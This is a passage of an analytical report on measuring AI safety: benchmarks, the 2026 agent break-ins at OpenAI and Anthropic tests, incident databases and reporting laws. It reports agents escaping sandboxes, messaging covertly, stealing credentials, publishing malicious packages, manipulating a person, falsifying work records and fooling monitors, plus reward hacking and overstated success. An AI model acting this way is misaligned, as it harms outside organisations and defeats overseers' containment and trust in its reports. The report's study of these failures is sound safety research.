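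The two sets of results are compatible. OpenAI's models often seem to have misunderstood the test's purpose, while peralice's experiment gave Fable 5.2 a hint that its behaviour was under examination. It is therefore unsafe to assume that awareness of being tested always makes scores too good, or to correct for it in the same direction every time.

Developers can make tests more realistic by basing them on past failures. After incidents with a model that works on long tasks, OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen. It says that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour once people used the model. That would suggest the test results can help predict behaviour in use, but the company gives no figures. It also introduced new monitoring and other safeguards around the same time, so the better behaviour may have had several causes.

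Researchers can also study real use instead of running tests. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, searched 8,600 real sessions with programming agents for two kinds of severe misbehaviour, overstating success and evading oversight. Each occurred in about 2 per cent of sessions. By Kaur's arithmetic, a few hundred realistic test tasks would almost certainly reveal behaviour this common. If a model shows neither behaviour in hundreds of test tasks, the tasks are probably unrealistic or the model has improved a great deal.

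Real use is also an imperfect measure. Monitors miss some misbehaviour, and OpenAI points out that safeguards which block an action also hide what the model would have done without them. Rare failures may take a long time to appear. Zhang's sessions came from a public collection and from the research organisation's own programming work, so other users may see a different rate. An agent can also overstate its success without harming anyone.

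### Two measures from December 2026

At the start of December 2026, two new sets of results let people compare the behaviour of many models at once. Gray Swan and the chipmaker NVIDIA added 12 tests to the Frontier Hazard Tracker, and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index.

| | Frontier Hazard Tracker | Artificial Analysis Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tests | 17 | 5 |
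| Main question | How do models behave as agents and under attack? | Do models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones? |
| Examples | Reward hacking, prompt injection | Requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons |

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the index starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgement, such as bias and manipulation. The index gives more weight to the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, but it also counts the share of harmless requests that the model answers, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first.

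The ranking of models can depend on how much weight a safety score gives to refusing harmful requests relative to answering harmless ones. Suppose model A refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests and answers 70 per cent of harmless ones, while model B refuses 90 per cent and answers 95 per cent. With equal weights, B scores higher, by 92.5 to 84. If refusals count four times as much as answers, A scores higher, by 92.4 to 91. Someone worried about weapons might reasonably prefer A, and a chemistry teacher would probably prefer B.

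Artificial Analysis introduces the index by citing recent incidents in which models did damage while persistently pursuing their goals. But the index measures refusals, and a model that refuses every request for a weapon can still do damage while carrying out a harmless request. The company plans to cover malicious use of tools in a later version. For now, the tracker is more relevant to incidents like the ones the company cites.

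The index also tests open models without extra safety filters, because anyone who downloads a model can run it that way. It tests closed models through their developers' services, where a filter may block a request before the model answers. This is a fair way to measure what a determined user could get, but a poor way to compare how well companies have trained the models themselves.

### Agreement between measures

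The two measures overlap too little for agreement between them to mean much. A model could rank first in the index because it refuses harmful requests and do badly in the tracker because it reward hacks, and both results could be right. A better comparison would use the same models and only the hazards that both measures cover, such as cyberattacks.

Even then, agreement between the two measures would be weaker evidence than it seems. NVIDIA helped Artificial Analysis develop the list of risks behind the index, and Gray Swan supported the work. The list has five broad areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human–AI interaction and bias. According to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the tracker covers the same five areas. Both measures could therefore miss a danger that isn't on the list. They could also agree because both reward general capability, so Artificial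 Analysis's plot of safety scores against intelligence scores is useful.

NVIDIA's involvement doesn't seem to have helped its own product. Prompt injection attacks against its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3 per cent of the time, the worst result that Fakti.bg reports.

A developer's models can do well on tests for one hazard and badly on tests for another, as Google's did. Among the results that Fakti.bg reports, Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst on reward hacking, while Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on prompt injection. Because these are different models, the results don't show that any one of them is strong against attackers and weak on reward hacking. The Gemini 4 models may do better than Gemini 3.8 Flash on both.

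There are still good reasons to expect a single model to handle one of the two hazards better than the other. Resisting prompt injection requires a model to ignore instructions that someone else has planted, while avoiding reward hacking requires it to leave a loophole alone when nobody has told it to use one. OpenAI's experiment suggests that safety goals may also conflict, since models that treated resisting planted instructions as their task gave less weight to genuine warnings. A developer that trains hard for one test could make its model worse on another.

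The measures also give conflicting results for open models. iAfrica reports that open models did worst in the tracker, but an open model from Z.ai scored best on AIR-Bench, one of the refusal benchmarks in the AI Safety Index. Refusing a harmful request in a chat may have little to do with behaving well as an agent.

Scorecards of companies' practices match the new results only loosely. The AI Safety Index ranks Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, followed by Google DeepMind and xAI. In Fakti.bg's article, OpenAI has the lowest reward-hacking rate (0.8 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra), followed by Anthropic (4.1 per cent for two models), xAI and Google. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.6, but with only four companies, a random order would match the scorecard at least this well about one time in five.

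A higher correlation wouldn't show that good practices cause good behaviour either, because the companies at the top of the scorecard also have some of the most capable models and the most money for safety research. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same companies over several generations of models and check whether changes in practices come before changes in scores, and whether those scores match what happens in use.

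## The AI agent break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, four leading AI developers disclosed that their agents had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations. The agents were taking tests of their hacking skills and went beyond the test, attacking targets that nobody had told them to attack. The disclosures allow a rough comparison between companies' grades for safety practices and real incidents. The four companies were the ones that the AI Safety Index ranked highest, which at first sight suggests that better grades don't predict safer outcomes.

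### Attacks that began as tests

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found a way to leave each other messages, got online and went looking for help with tasks that were often impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories.

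OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its Claude models had broken into three organisations since April. Irregular, an outside contractor, supplied the tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. One model got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 systems downloaded and ran. Anthropic later found a fourth break-in, from January.

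Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported further cases on 4 August. It had run a fictional hacking exercise 122 times with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, this time deliberately giving them internet access. ARY News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reports that the agents took 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs, and that Anthropic's agent took 17 of those actions. In the worst case, it invented online identities to try to get a person to approve malicious code. AISI found no real-world harm.

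Meta has also reported a break-in, according to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. Meta's case and one at Google occurred during tests by Irregular.

These events count as outcomes because developers lost control of their agents and outsiders' systems were compromised. The damage was small compared with the catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent, so the break-ins are weak evidence of whether a practice would prevent such a catastrophe.

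### The safeguards already in place

OpenAI and Anthropic both had practices that should have helped:

| Company | Practice in place | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Isolated test environment, checked beforehand | Agents found unknown flaws in software inside it |
| OpenAI | Monitoring of the reasoning that models write out | It did not run on these tests |
| OpenAI | Security alerts and staff on call | Staff advised that a suspicious test could continue |
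| Anthropic | Test environments meant to have no internet access | Nobody noticed that the connection was open |
| Anthropic | Monitoring of its own agents and of some test records | It missed tests by outside contractors above all |
| Anthropic | Checks of models' behaviour before release | They gave no warning of behaviour this serious |
| Anthropic | Review of training tasks for loopholes | Some flawed tasks got through |

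OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of programming agents, so it would have scored "yes" on an indicator of whether a company monitors its models. The attack nevertheless came from a place where the monitors were switched off. OpenAI says its present system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. But it made that estimate after an investigation in which it used hindsight to improve the monitors, so the July version might have done worse.

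Some warnings did reach people, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. An agent first left a message for others on 12 May, and later that month an internal team noticed both the messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led responders to a test in which agents were using the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Agents knocked out an internal service on 4 July. Security staff repaired it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The agents had a new message board a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

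Two of the five links between a pledge and an outcome failed at OpenAI. The company had monitoring in place, but it did not cover the tests that needed it. The security alerts worked, but the people who received them left the agents running, much as managers at Texas City restarted the tower despite knowing that a level gauge was faulty.

OpenAI had published little that would have prepared a reader for this. The Future of Life Institute ranked the company first for risk assessment in its July index because OpenAI ran a broad set of tests and used a variety of outside testers. The reviewers could not know how well OpenAI contained the models it was testing.

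Anthropic had given more warning. Its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, had described milder forms of two faults it later found in the break-ins: recklessness in pursuit of a task, and explaining away evidence that a target was real. But the company had not expected them to be this severe. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as very low in February and raised the rating to low in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. None of the break-ins was a catastrophe, so they don't refute the February rating. But they count against the checks before release, which by the company's own account "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". The index had credited Anthropic with solid tests for this kind of misbehaviour.

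Anthropic changed its explanation of the break-ins within weeks. On 30 July it called them closer to an operational failure than a failure to train the models well, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. It withdrew that view in a later assessment, after researchers replayed parts of the record for one model, Claude Mythos 5, edited to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Both the safety practice and the model's training had therefore failed, since nobody had checked the internet connection, and training should have made the model behave safely even with the connection open.

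Most of this information comes from the companies themselves. METR's two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and excluded its own investigation and repairs from the review, so METR did not check OpenAI's account of which safeguards had failed. METR has since agreed to also investigate Anthropic's cases.

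### The top four of nine

The Summer 2026 index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before any of these disclosures. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta took the first four places, with an average score of 2.07. The other five companies averaged 0.64.

Before calculating how surprising this is, we need to know whether any of the other five has had a case since. None seems to have disclosed a comparable break-in, but the evidence is patchy, particularly for Mistral:

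- **Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai.** Reuters went through more than 200 documents and interviewed a dozen people. As Cybernews' *China’s AI agents can lie and scheme* reports, it found agents on Chinese models that deceived their testers, but none that had escaped to the wider internet by themselves. Z.ai did review its security after an incident that the article does not describe.
- **xAI.** Playtech's *Grok, inteligența artificială a lui Elon Musk, a încercat să acceseze e-mailuri* describes an experiment by a security company, NewCore. In five days its staff recorded 31 attempts by xAI's Grok to read their connected accounts, such as email and calendars, without a request. NewCore's own safeguard blocked them all. xAI said the behaviour was an intended feature. The users had connected these accounts themselves, so this was not a break-in at a third party, though a broader definition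 might include it.

There are 126 ways to choose four companies out of nine. If break-ins were unrelated to grades and every set of four was equally likely, the top four would come up by chance once in 126 times, or 0.8 per cent. The figure changes with small decisions about what to count. This table gives the chance that the affected companies would rank at least this high, judged by the sum of their ranks:

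| Companies counted | Ranks in the index | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 in 126 |
| The same without Google | 1, 2, 4 | 1 in 42 |
| All four and xAI | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 1 in 32 |

Anyone who would have found it just as striking if the bottom four had been affected should double these chances.

The pattern is also less of a forecast than it appears, because Anthropic's break-ins of January and April had already happened when the institute stopped collecting evidence. Neither Anthropic nor the reviewers knew about them when the reviewers gave the company the best grade of the nine. At most, the index predicted which companies would later disclose an incident.

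If a result would rarely happen by chance alone, chance is a poor explanation for it, but that doesn't establish which other explanation is right. Few people would believe that publishing a safety framework causes agents to break into other companies.

### Exposure

All the known break-ins happened while someone was testing a model's hacking skills with its usual safeguards reduced. Developers reduce the safeguards because a filter that blocks attacks would hide what the model can do. A company that never runs such tests can't have this kind of accident. The four companies with break-ins had grades between D+ and C+ for risk assessment, and the other five had a D- or an F. Part of the index therefore measures how often a company runs the kind of test in which these accidents happen.

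Testing did contribute to the break-ins in this narrow sense, but a company wouldn't necessarily be safer without it. The same models would then reach customers before anyone knew what they could do, although customers' versions have safeguards that the tests lacked.

The highest-ranked companies also have some of the most capable models. OpenAI's agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws, and weaker agents would not have escaped. Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot, a Chinese developer outside the index, rivals the leading American models on common benchmarks. The American company Frontier Security reported that K3 also escaped from a test environment, built by AISI, but did not then attack anyone. Frontier Security thought that the model lacked adequate safeguards. Escapes are therefore not limited to companies with good grades, though this is a single case, reported by a company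 in the security business.

Computer security researchers have had the same problem when studying ordinary companies. In *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (2021), Daniel Woods and Rainer Böhme reviewed studies of cyber incidents and the defences against them. In simple comparisons, organisations that spent more on security or installed software updates seemed to be compromised more often. Woods and Böhme attributed this to differences in how much there was to attack at each organisation and how hard attackers tried. In studies that accounted for both, security measures helped explain which organisations were compromised, especially when researchers measured security in several ways.

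An invented example shows how a useful defence can look harmful. Suppose it halves the chance of a breach for every company, and companies that attackers often target are more likely to install it:

| | With the defence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Often targeted | 160 of 800 breached (20%) | 80 of 200 breached (40%) |
| Rarely targeted | 4 of 200 breached (2%) | 32 of 800 breached (4%) |
| All companies | 164 of 1,000 breached (16.4%) | 112 of 1,000 breached (11.2%) |

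In each of the two rows above the bottom one, companies with the defence have half the risk of companies without it. In the bottom row, the defence appears to raise the risk by almost half. This is confounding by exposure, and the remedy is to compare companies that face similar risks.

That remedy isn't available for the nine AI developers, because it requires some companies with highly capable agents, frequent hacking tests and poor safety practices, and others with the opposite combination. Among the nine, capability, testing and good grades mostly go together, so nearly all the companies sit in the top left and bottom right cells of the table. Statistical adjustment can't replace the missing comparisons, however carefully someone measures exposure.

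Differences in exposure also make it hard to turn the break-ins into comparable rates. Anthropic found six runs with break-ins among the first 141,006 it searched, or about one in 23,500. AISI found unauthorised actions in ten of 122 runs, or about one in 12. But AISI gave its agents internet access and counted any forbidden action, while Anthropic counted only break-ins and included many runs that may never have used the internet. Even AISI's figures don't allow a fair ranking of the two developers, because the news reports don't break down the 122 runs by model. The 19 unauthorised actions also came from only ten runs, so they can't be treated as 19 independent events.

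### Finding a break-in and admitting to it

An outsider learns of a break-in only if somebody notices it and makes it public. Both depend on safety practices:

| Break-in | When it happened | When the developer recognised it | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | A security alert, then contact with the victim |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | A search of old records after OpenAI's disclosure |
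| Anthropic, a fourth case | January | August | Gathering further records for METR |

The office of US Rep. Casar pointed out in a letter that Anthropic's earliest known case at the time had gone unnoticed for about three months. The office also said there was no evidence that the company's own systems would ever have caught the break-ins. The two victims that Anthropic could reach had not noticed them either. If OpenAI had said nothing, Anthropic might still have no known break-ins on its record, along with its top ranking in the index.

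Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, which a Claude model reviewed, and the company found no further cases as serious as the four. Because the search was so large, this is some evidence that no other case as serious exists, though a model did the reviewing and an earlier search of the same kind had missed the January case. A report of no break-ins from a company that has never looked is almost no evidence that none happened.

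The effect on a comparison can be very large. The chance that the public hears of a break-in at a company is

chance of a break-in × chance of finding it × chance of disclosing it

Suppose a careful company has a 20 per cent chance of a break-in over a year, finds 90 per cent of its break-ins and discloses 90 per cent of those it finds. The public then has a 16 per cent chance of hearing about one. A careless company has a 40 per cent chance of a break-in, but finds only 20 per cent of its break-ins and discloses 20 per cent of those it finds. The public then has a 1.6 per cent chance of hearing about one, about a tenth of the chance for the careful company, even though a break-in is twice as likely.

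Large break-ins should be harder to miss, because the victim may notice. Hugging Face had announced the attack on it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. But a victim can't always tell whose agents attacked it. Inc. Russia reports that in September and October, more than a dozen agents in the Chinese company Tencent's cloud service made about 2,800 attempts to get into a map service owned by Alibaba. Researchers found no sign that the agents had reached closed systems. Nobody has established who developed the model, so an incident like this can't count against any company's grade.

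Agents can also make detection harder. OpenAI's agents wrongly assumed that the scoring software would read through their work, and looked for ways to falsify the record of what they had done. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it examined. At Anthropic, new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed the case with the malicious package, because they also accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

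Developers can also be easily discouraged from disclosing incidents. METR admits that it worried about deterring other developers from inviting investigators, and that this influenced decisions about wording and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. The concern is reasonable, because marking companies down for every incident they disclose would reward them for not looking. The Decoder reports that METR's research had documented dozens of other agent incidents across all the major AI companies, and that METR wants developers to log such incidents systematically. If every company kept a log by the same rules, comparisons between them would depend much less on which ones had chosen to disclose incidents.

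### One contractor, several cases

The figure of 1 in 126 is also valid only if break-ins at different companies are independent of each other. But Irregular built the tests in all four of Anthropic's cases, and Meta's and Google's cases also arose in its tests. In August, OpenAI disclosed that a faulty setup at Irregular had let OpenAI's agents onto the internet, in a separate incident from the attack on Hugging Face.

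Cases that share a cause are weaker evidence than the same number of independent cases. Suppose a single mistake in how Irregular set up its tests caused the break-ins at Anthropic, Google and Meta. The attack on Hugging Face had a different cause, so there would be two independent events instead of four. The chance that two companies picked at random from the nine would both be in the top four is 4/9 × 3/8, or 1 in 6, so that result would not be surprising.

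If Irregular worked only for the top four companies, that would fully explain its share of the cases, because the mistake could not have affected the other five, whatever their practices were. Reviewers reward companies for hiring a specialist to test for dangerous capabilities, so the same contract could lead to both a good grade for testing and a break-in.

Anthropic relied largely on one layer of protection, the setup of the test environment, which an outside firm managed. The Texas City refinery, by contrast, had several barriers on paper, but all of them had decayed. None of the index's 37 indicators covers the security of a contractor's test environment.

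### Comparisons inside a company

The break-ins led to some better evidence about individual practices, from experiments that kept the model the same and changed the safeguard. After the attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it during a hacking exercise. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers' versions have.

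This evidence about the link between a practice and a model's behaviour is stronger than any comparison of company grades, because the model and the task did not change. But it comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that its products are safe and designed the test after it knew what had gone wrong. The finding also doesn't show how to run the original tests safely, because they were meant to measure the model without such restraints.

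Anthropic tries to remove training tasks that a model can pass by cheating, because a model rewarded for cheating may learn to do whatever earns a high score. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. To see what happens without this work, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks with known loopholes. The model then broke out of simulated test environments and attacked simulated companies, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's released models.

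The flawed tasks probably caused the change, given the comparison with the earlier version of the model. But the experiment doesn't show how much the real review achieved, because a training programme made up of 80 loopholes is far worse than an ordinary one with a few, and the attacks took place in a simulation. Anthropic suspects that its review prevented more serious incidents, which is plausible but untested. Its released models did better in the simulation, but models from the company had also broken into four organisations.

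A simple comparison of monitored and unmonitored work inside OpenAI would be less reliable than either experiment. The attack came from unmonitored tests, but in those tests OpenAI also asked agents to hack and removed their other safeguards. Differences in exposure can distort comparisons within a company as well as between companies.

### Practices that followed the break-ins

Both companies added practices quickly. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning whenever the model uses tools in training or tests, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. After the most serious alerts, staff must stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

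Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. It also paused its riskier training for several weeks. Nolan (2026) noted that it was the second of the leading developers to reveal such a pause. Anthropic built a filter that blocks attempts to escape a test as they happen. Outside testers must now cut off internet access by default, check that the tasks can be solved, and state in the instructions what is out of bounds.

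Both companies had already weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own, according to the Future of Life Institute. Earlier in the year they had said they supported the option of a pause, but only if several companies in several countries stopped together. These later statements gave little reason to expect either company to stop any training without its competitors. The pauses were short and partial, however, and each company was repairing a fault that had already embarrassed it, so they are weak evidence that either would stop for a danger that was not yet apparent.

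These new practices will complicate later comparisons of safety scores with incidents. Suppose two companies each score 2.0, then one has a break-in and improves its monitoring, which raises its next score to 2.3. A researcher who compares the new scores with past incidents will find that the higher-scoring company had the break-in. This is reverse causation, as on the building sites where managers held more safety briefings after a bad month. For the same reason, an indicator such as "monitors all tests of its most capable models" partly reflects which companies have already had an accident.

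Anthropic made at least one change months before it knew of any break-in. In early April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work because its models had become more attractive to attackers. A scorecard that gives only the current state of each practice doesn't show that this change came before the company's August response to the break-ins. A researcher who knew when each practice changed and when each break-in happened, not just when it was disclosed, could at least exclude practices adopted too late to prevent any of them.

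## Incident records as a measure of outcomes

To test whether an indicator predicts safer outcomes, a researcher needs both the dates when each company changed its practices and a reliable record of the harm that followed. Two public databases record AI incidents, and governments have begun to make developers report the most serious ones. These records help people learn what can go wrong, but so far they can't show which developers are safer.

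### Two ways of collecting incidents

The researcher Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database in 2018 to give AI something like aviation's archive of past accidents. Anyone can submit a report of harm or near harm, usually a news article, and human editors decide whether AI played a large enough part to include it. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. TechRound (2026) gives 346 for 2025. Editors keep adding incidents from earlier years, so a year's total depends on when someone looks it up.

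The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process:

1. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event.
2. A small language model discards AI-related events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused actual harm, hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm, and unrelated events.
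3. The models classify each article in the same way, and the most common answer decides the event's label.
4. The system looks for similar events already in the monitor, and a language model decides whether to merge them.

The monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, its highest monthly count until then, and averaged 326 a month over six months. That average amounts to about 3,900 a year, more than ten times the AI Incident Database's figure for 2025. By early December 2026, the monitor's total, including hazards, had reached about 19,500.

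### What counts as one incident

Some of this gap comes from the OECD's wider search, which covers many languages. There is also no standard unit to count. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

Neither total reflects severity. The AI Incident Database has one entry for a Taiwanese fraud ring that allegedly used voice-changing software to cheat more than 20,000 people, and two for a pair of delivery robots that crashed into bus shelters in Chicago.

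The OECD's hazards include events that are hardly dangerous. Its monitor, *AIM*, lists a former OpenAI researcher's warning about falling property prices and a plan to put a data centre into orbit. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called in September 2026 for slower AI development to make AI safer, the OECD added two separate hazards to its count.

Safety tests can also raise the incident count. In December the monitor classified as an incident a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network in Britain. The same entry covers a real attack on Canadian government networks, and that attack also has a separate entry. If tests count as incidents, companies that allow more testing will have more incidents by definition.

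Most entries also concern harms that frontier developers' practices would do little to prevent. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, about half of reported incidents involve systems that generate video, voices or images. A better whistleblowing policy at Anthropic, for example, would not stop someone from using another company's software to fake a celebrity's endorsement. The total number of incidents is therefore a poor measure of outcomes at frontier developers.

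### Why the count rises

Part of the increase comes from how hard the editors look for incidents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 109 new entries for February to April 2026, and the next roundup, for May to July, lists 148, or 36 per cent more. But 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because Atherton became interested in the country's election and worked backwards through its local news. Of the first 122 of the 148 entries, only 41 describe incidents dated May to July, and one of the others is a wrongful arrest from 2021. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

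Press attention also affects incident counts, since both databases rely heavily on news reports. The OECD notes that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, although the media seem to be paying more attention to them. The falling share might mean that AI is becoming safer relative to its use, or only that journalists are writing more about other AI topics, such as companies' share prices.

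Definitions and methods also change. The OECD switched to language models in November 2024 and is still reclassifying older events. Its system adds articles to an event for four days. Later articles are likely to become separate events, so the system could count a long court case several times.

Wider use can also raise the count, so the count alone can't show whether incidents per use rose or fell. The AI Incident Database's count rose by 55 per cent from 2024 to 2025. Incidents per use would have fallen by 22 per cent if people used AI twice as much in 2025, but risen by 24 per cent if use grew by only a quarter.

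### The missing denominator

Airlines can divide accidents by flights or by hours in the air. AI has no agreed equivalent, because a ten-second question and an agent's week-long task both count as one session. If incidents tripled while conversations doubled and hours of agent work increased tenfold, incidents per conversation would rise by 50 per cent, but incidents per hour of agent work would fall by 70 per cent. Hours of agent work would be the better denominator for break-ins by agents, and conversations for bad medical advice.

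Outsiders can't calculate either rate. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) points out that the companies keep most of the data on how people use their models. Nobody has complete usage data for open models that people run on their own computers.

Surveys can measure the rate of incidents because they also count organisations that had none. In a survey that Stanford HAI ran with the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8 per cent in both 2024 and 2025, even though the AI Incident Database's count rose sharply. But among organisations with incidents, the share that had three to five rose from 30 to 50 per cent. The survey left out China and relied on what organisations noticed and were willing to admit. It also covered businesses in general, so it provides little evidence about the developers whose practices scorecards grade.

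### What the law requires

Companies know far more about their own failures than journalists do, but they have reasons to keep quiet. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) explains that a frank internal account of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and the parties to roughly two thousand similar lawsuits were waiting for the result. Instead of writing such accounts, many companies collect user complaints and bug reports, which do not use the word "harm".

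Reporting laws could overcome this reluctance. Here are the main ones that apply to developers of the most capable models, along with the American government's unfinished plans:

| | What developers must report | To whom | What becomes public | First data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days | A yearly summary, anonymised and combined | From January 2027 |
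| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents, defined much as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | A yearly report by the office | The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so a full year of data can't exist before 2028 |
| European Union, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | "Serious incidents", such as deaths or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities; the code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days | No requirement to publish the reports | No date for public data, though the duty began in August 2025 |
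| United States, Super Intelligence Force | Security incidents, without a published definition | The government and the organisations affected | Undecided | Recommendations due around 1 February 2027 |

California's definition is narrow. It covers stolen model weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The only category that doesn't require actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

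The agent break-ins of 2026 injured nobody, so lawyers could argue over whether any of them had to be reported. California might therefore report zero incidents for 2026, even though four leading developers lost control of their agents that year.

The summary would be of limited use even with a broader definition, because California will remove the company names. Researchers need to know which company had each incident to test whether a practice predicts incidents. State officials and the AI Office in Brussels will have the names. Either could compare incidents with practices and publish the result without naming companies, although there are so few companies that it would be hard to keep them anonymous.

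The federal plans are less definite. President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and gave it 120 days to report. One of its tasks is to review how government agencies learn about AI breaches and failures, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, who heads the force, is considering mandatory reporting.

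Later that month the group said that notification was already mandatory, after Anthropic told the State Department that its agents had submitted 20 visa applications. But UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the published account includes no penalties and no way to check compliance. Such a statement may make companies notify the government sooner, but it won't produce comparable data until someone defines what counts as an incident.

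McGregor recommends that governments start with security incidents, because they already have long experience of collecting reports about software flaws. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, would define terms and set out a path to federal reporting, which would be voluntary at first. Starting with security incidents is probably the easiest way to get a system running, but the resulting data would include little about harms such as a chatbot encouraging a suicidal user.

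### How many incidents a comparison needs

Even complete records may contain too few serious incidents. If there were no incidents in n trials, the highest rate that is still consistent with the record, at the usual 95 per cent level, is about 3/n. This comes from asking at what rate p a clean record would have a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 300 releases of new models without a disaster, the risk per release could still be as high as 1 per cent. After a million agent sessions without one, the risk per session could still be three in a million, which would mean 3,000 disasters a year for a service with a billion sessions a year.

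Comparing two groups of companies is harder still. As in the refinery example, researchers would need almost seventy incidents to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting, at the 5 per cent level, that a practice halves the rate. If both groups had equal exposure, that would mean about 46 incidents in the group without the practice and 23 in the group with it. At one serious incident a year in the group without the practice, collecting that many would take about 46 years.

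Smaller effects are much harder to detect. If a practice cut incidents by a fifth, as certification seems to have done for workplace injuries, researchers would need about 350 incidents without the practice and 280 with it to detect the difference. They would need even more if some incidents shared a cause, such as a contractor's mistake.

Workplace injuries are far more common than AI disasters, but a single company's injury rate still varies mostly by chance. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (2020), by Matthew Hallowell and colleagues, examined the total recordable incident rate, which is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours of work. It attributed 96 to 98 per cent of the variation in the rate to chance and found no discernible link between the rate and deaths.

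A company with ten injuries in two million hours, for example, has a rate of 1.0 per 200,000 hours. Because ten is a small number, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate is wide, from about 0.5 to 1.8, so a competitor with a rate of 0.7 may be no safer. The uncertainty is proportionally greater for an AI developer with four serious incidents in a year, whose true annual average could be anywhere from about one to ten.

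Misbehaviour is easier to measure when it is common, as with the 2 per cent rates Zhang found among programming agents. With 8,600 independent sessions, the margin of error would be only about 0.3 percentage points, and a developer could detect a halving of the rate within weeks. It is hard to know, however, whether fewer small failures would mean fewer large ones.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, such as when a filter blocks an agent's attempt to leave its test environment. Near misses can be common enough to measure a practice's effect when serious incidents are too rare. If there are 50 near misses for every serious incident, and a practice halves both, researchers who count near misses could detect the effect in about a fiftieth of the time.

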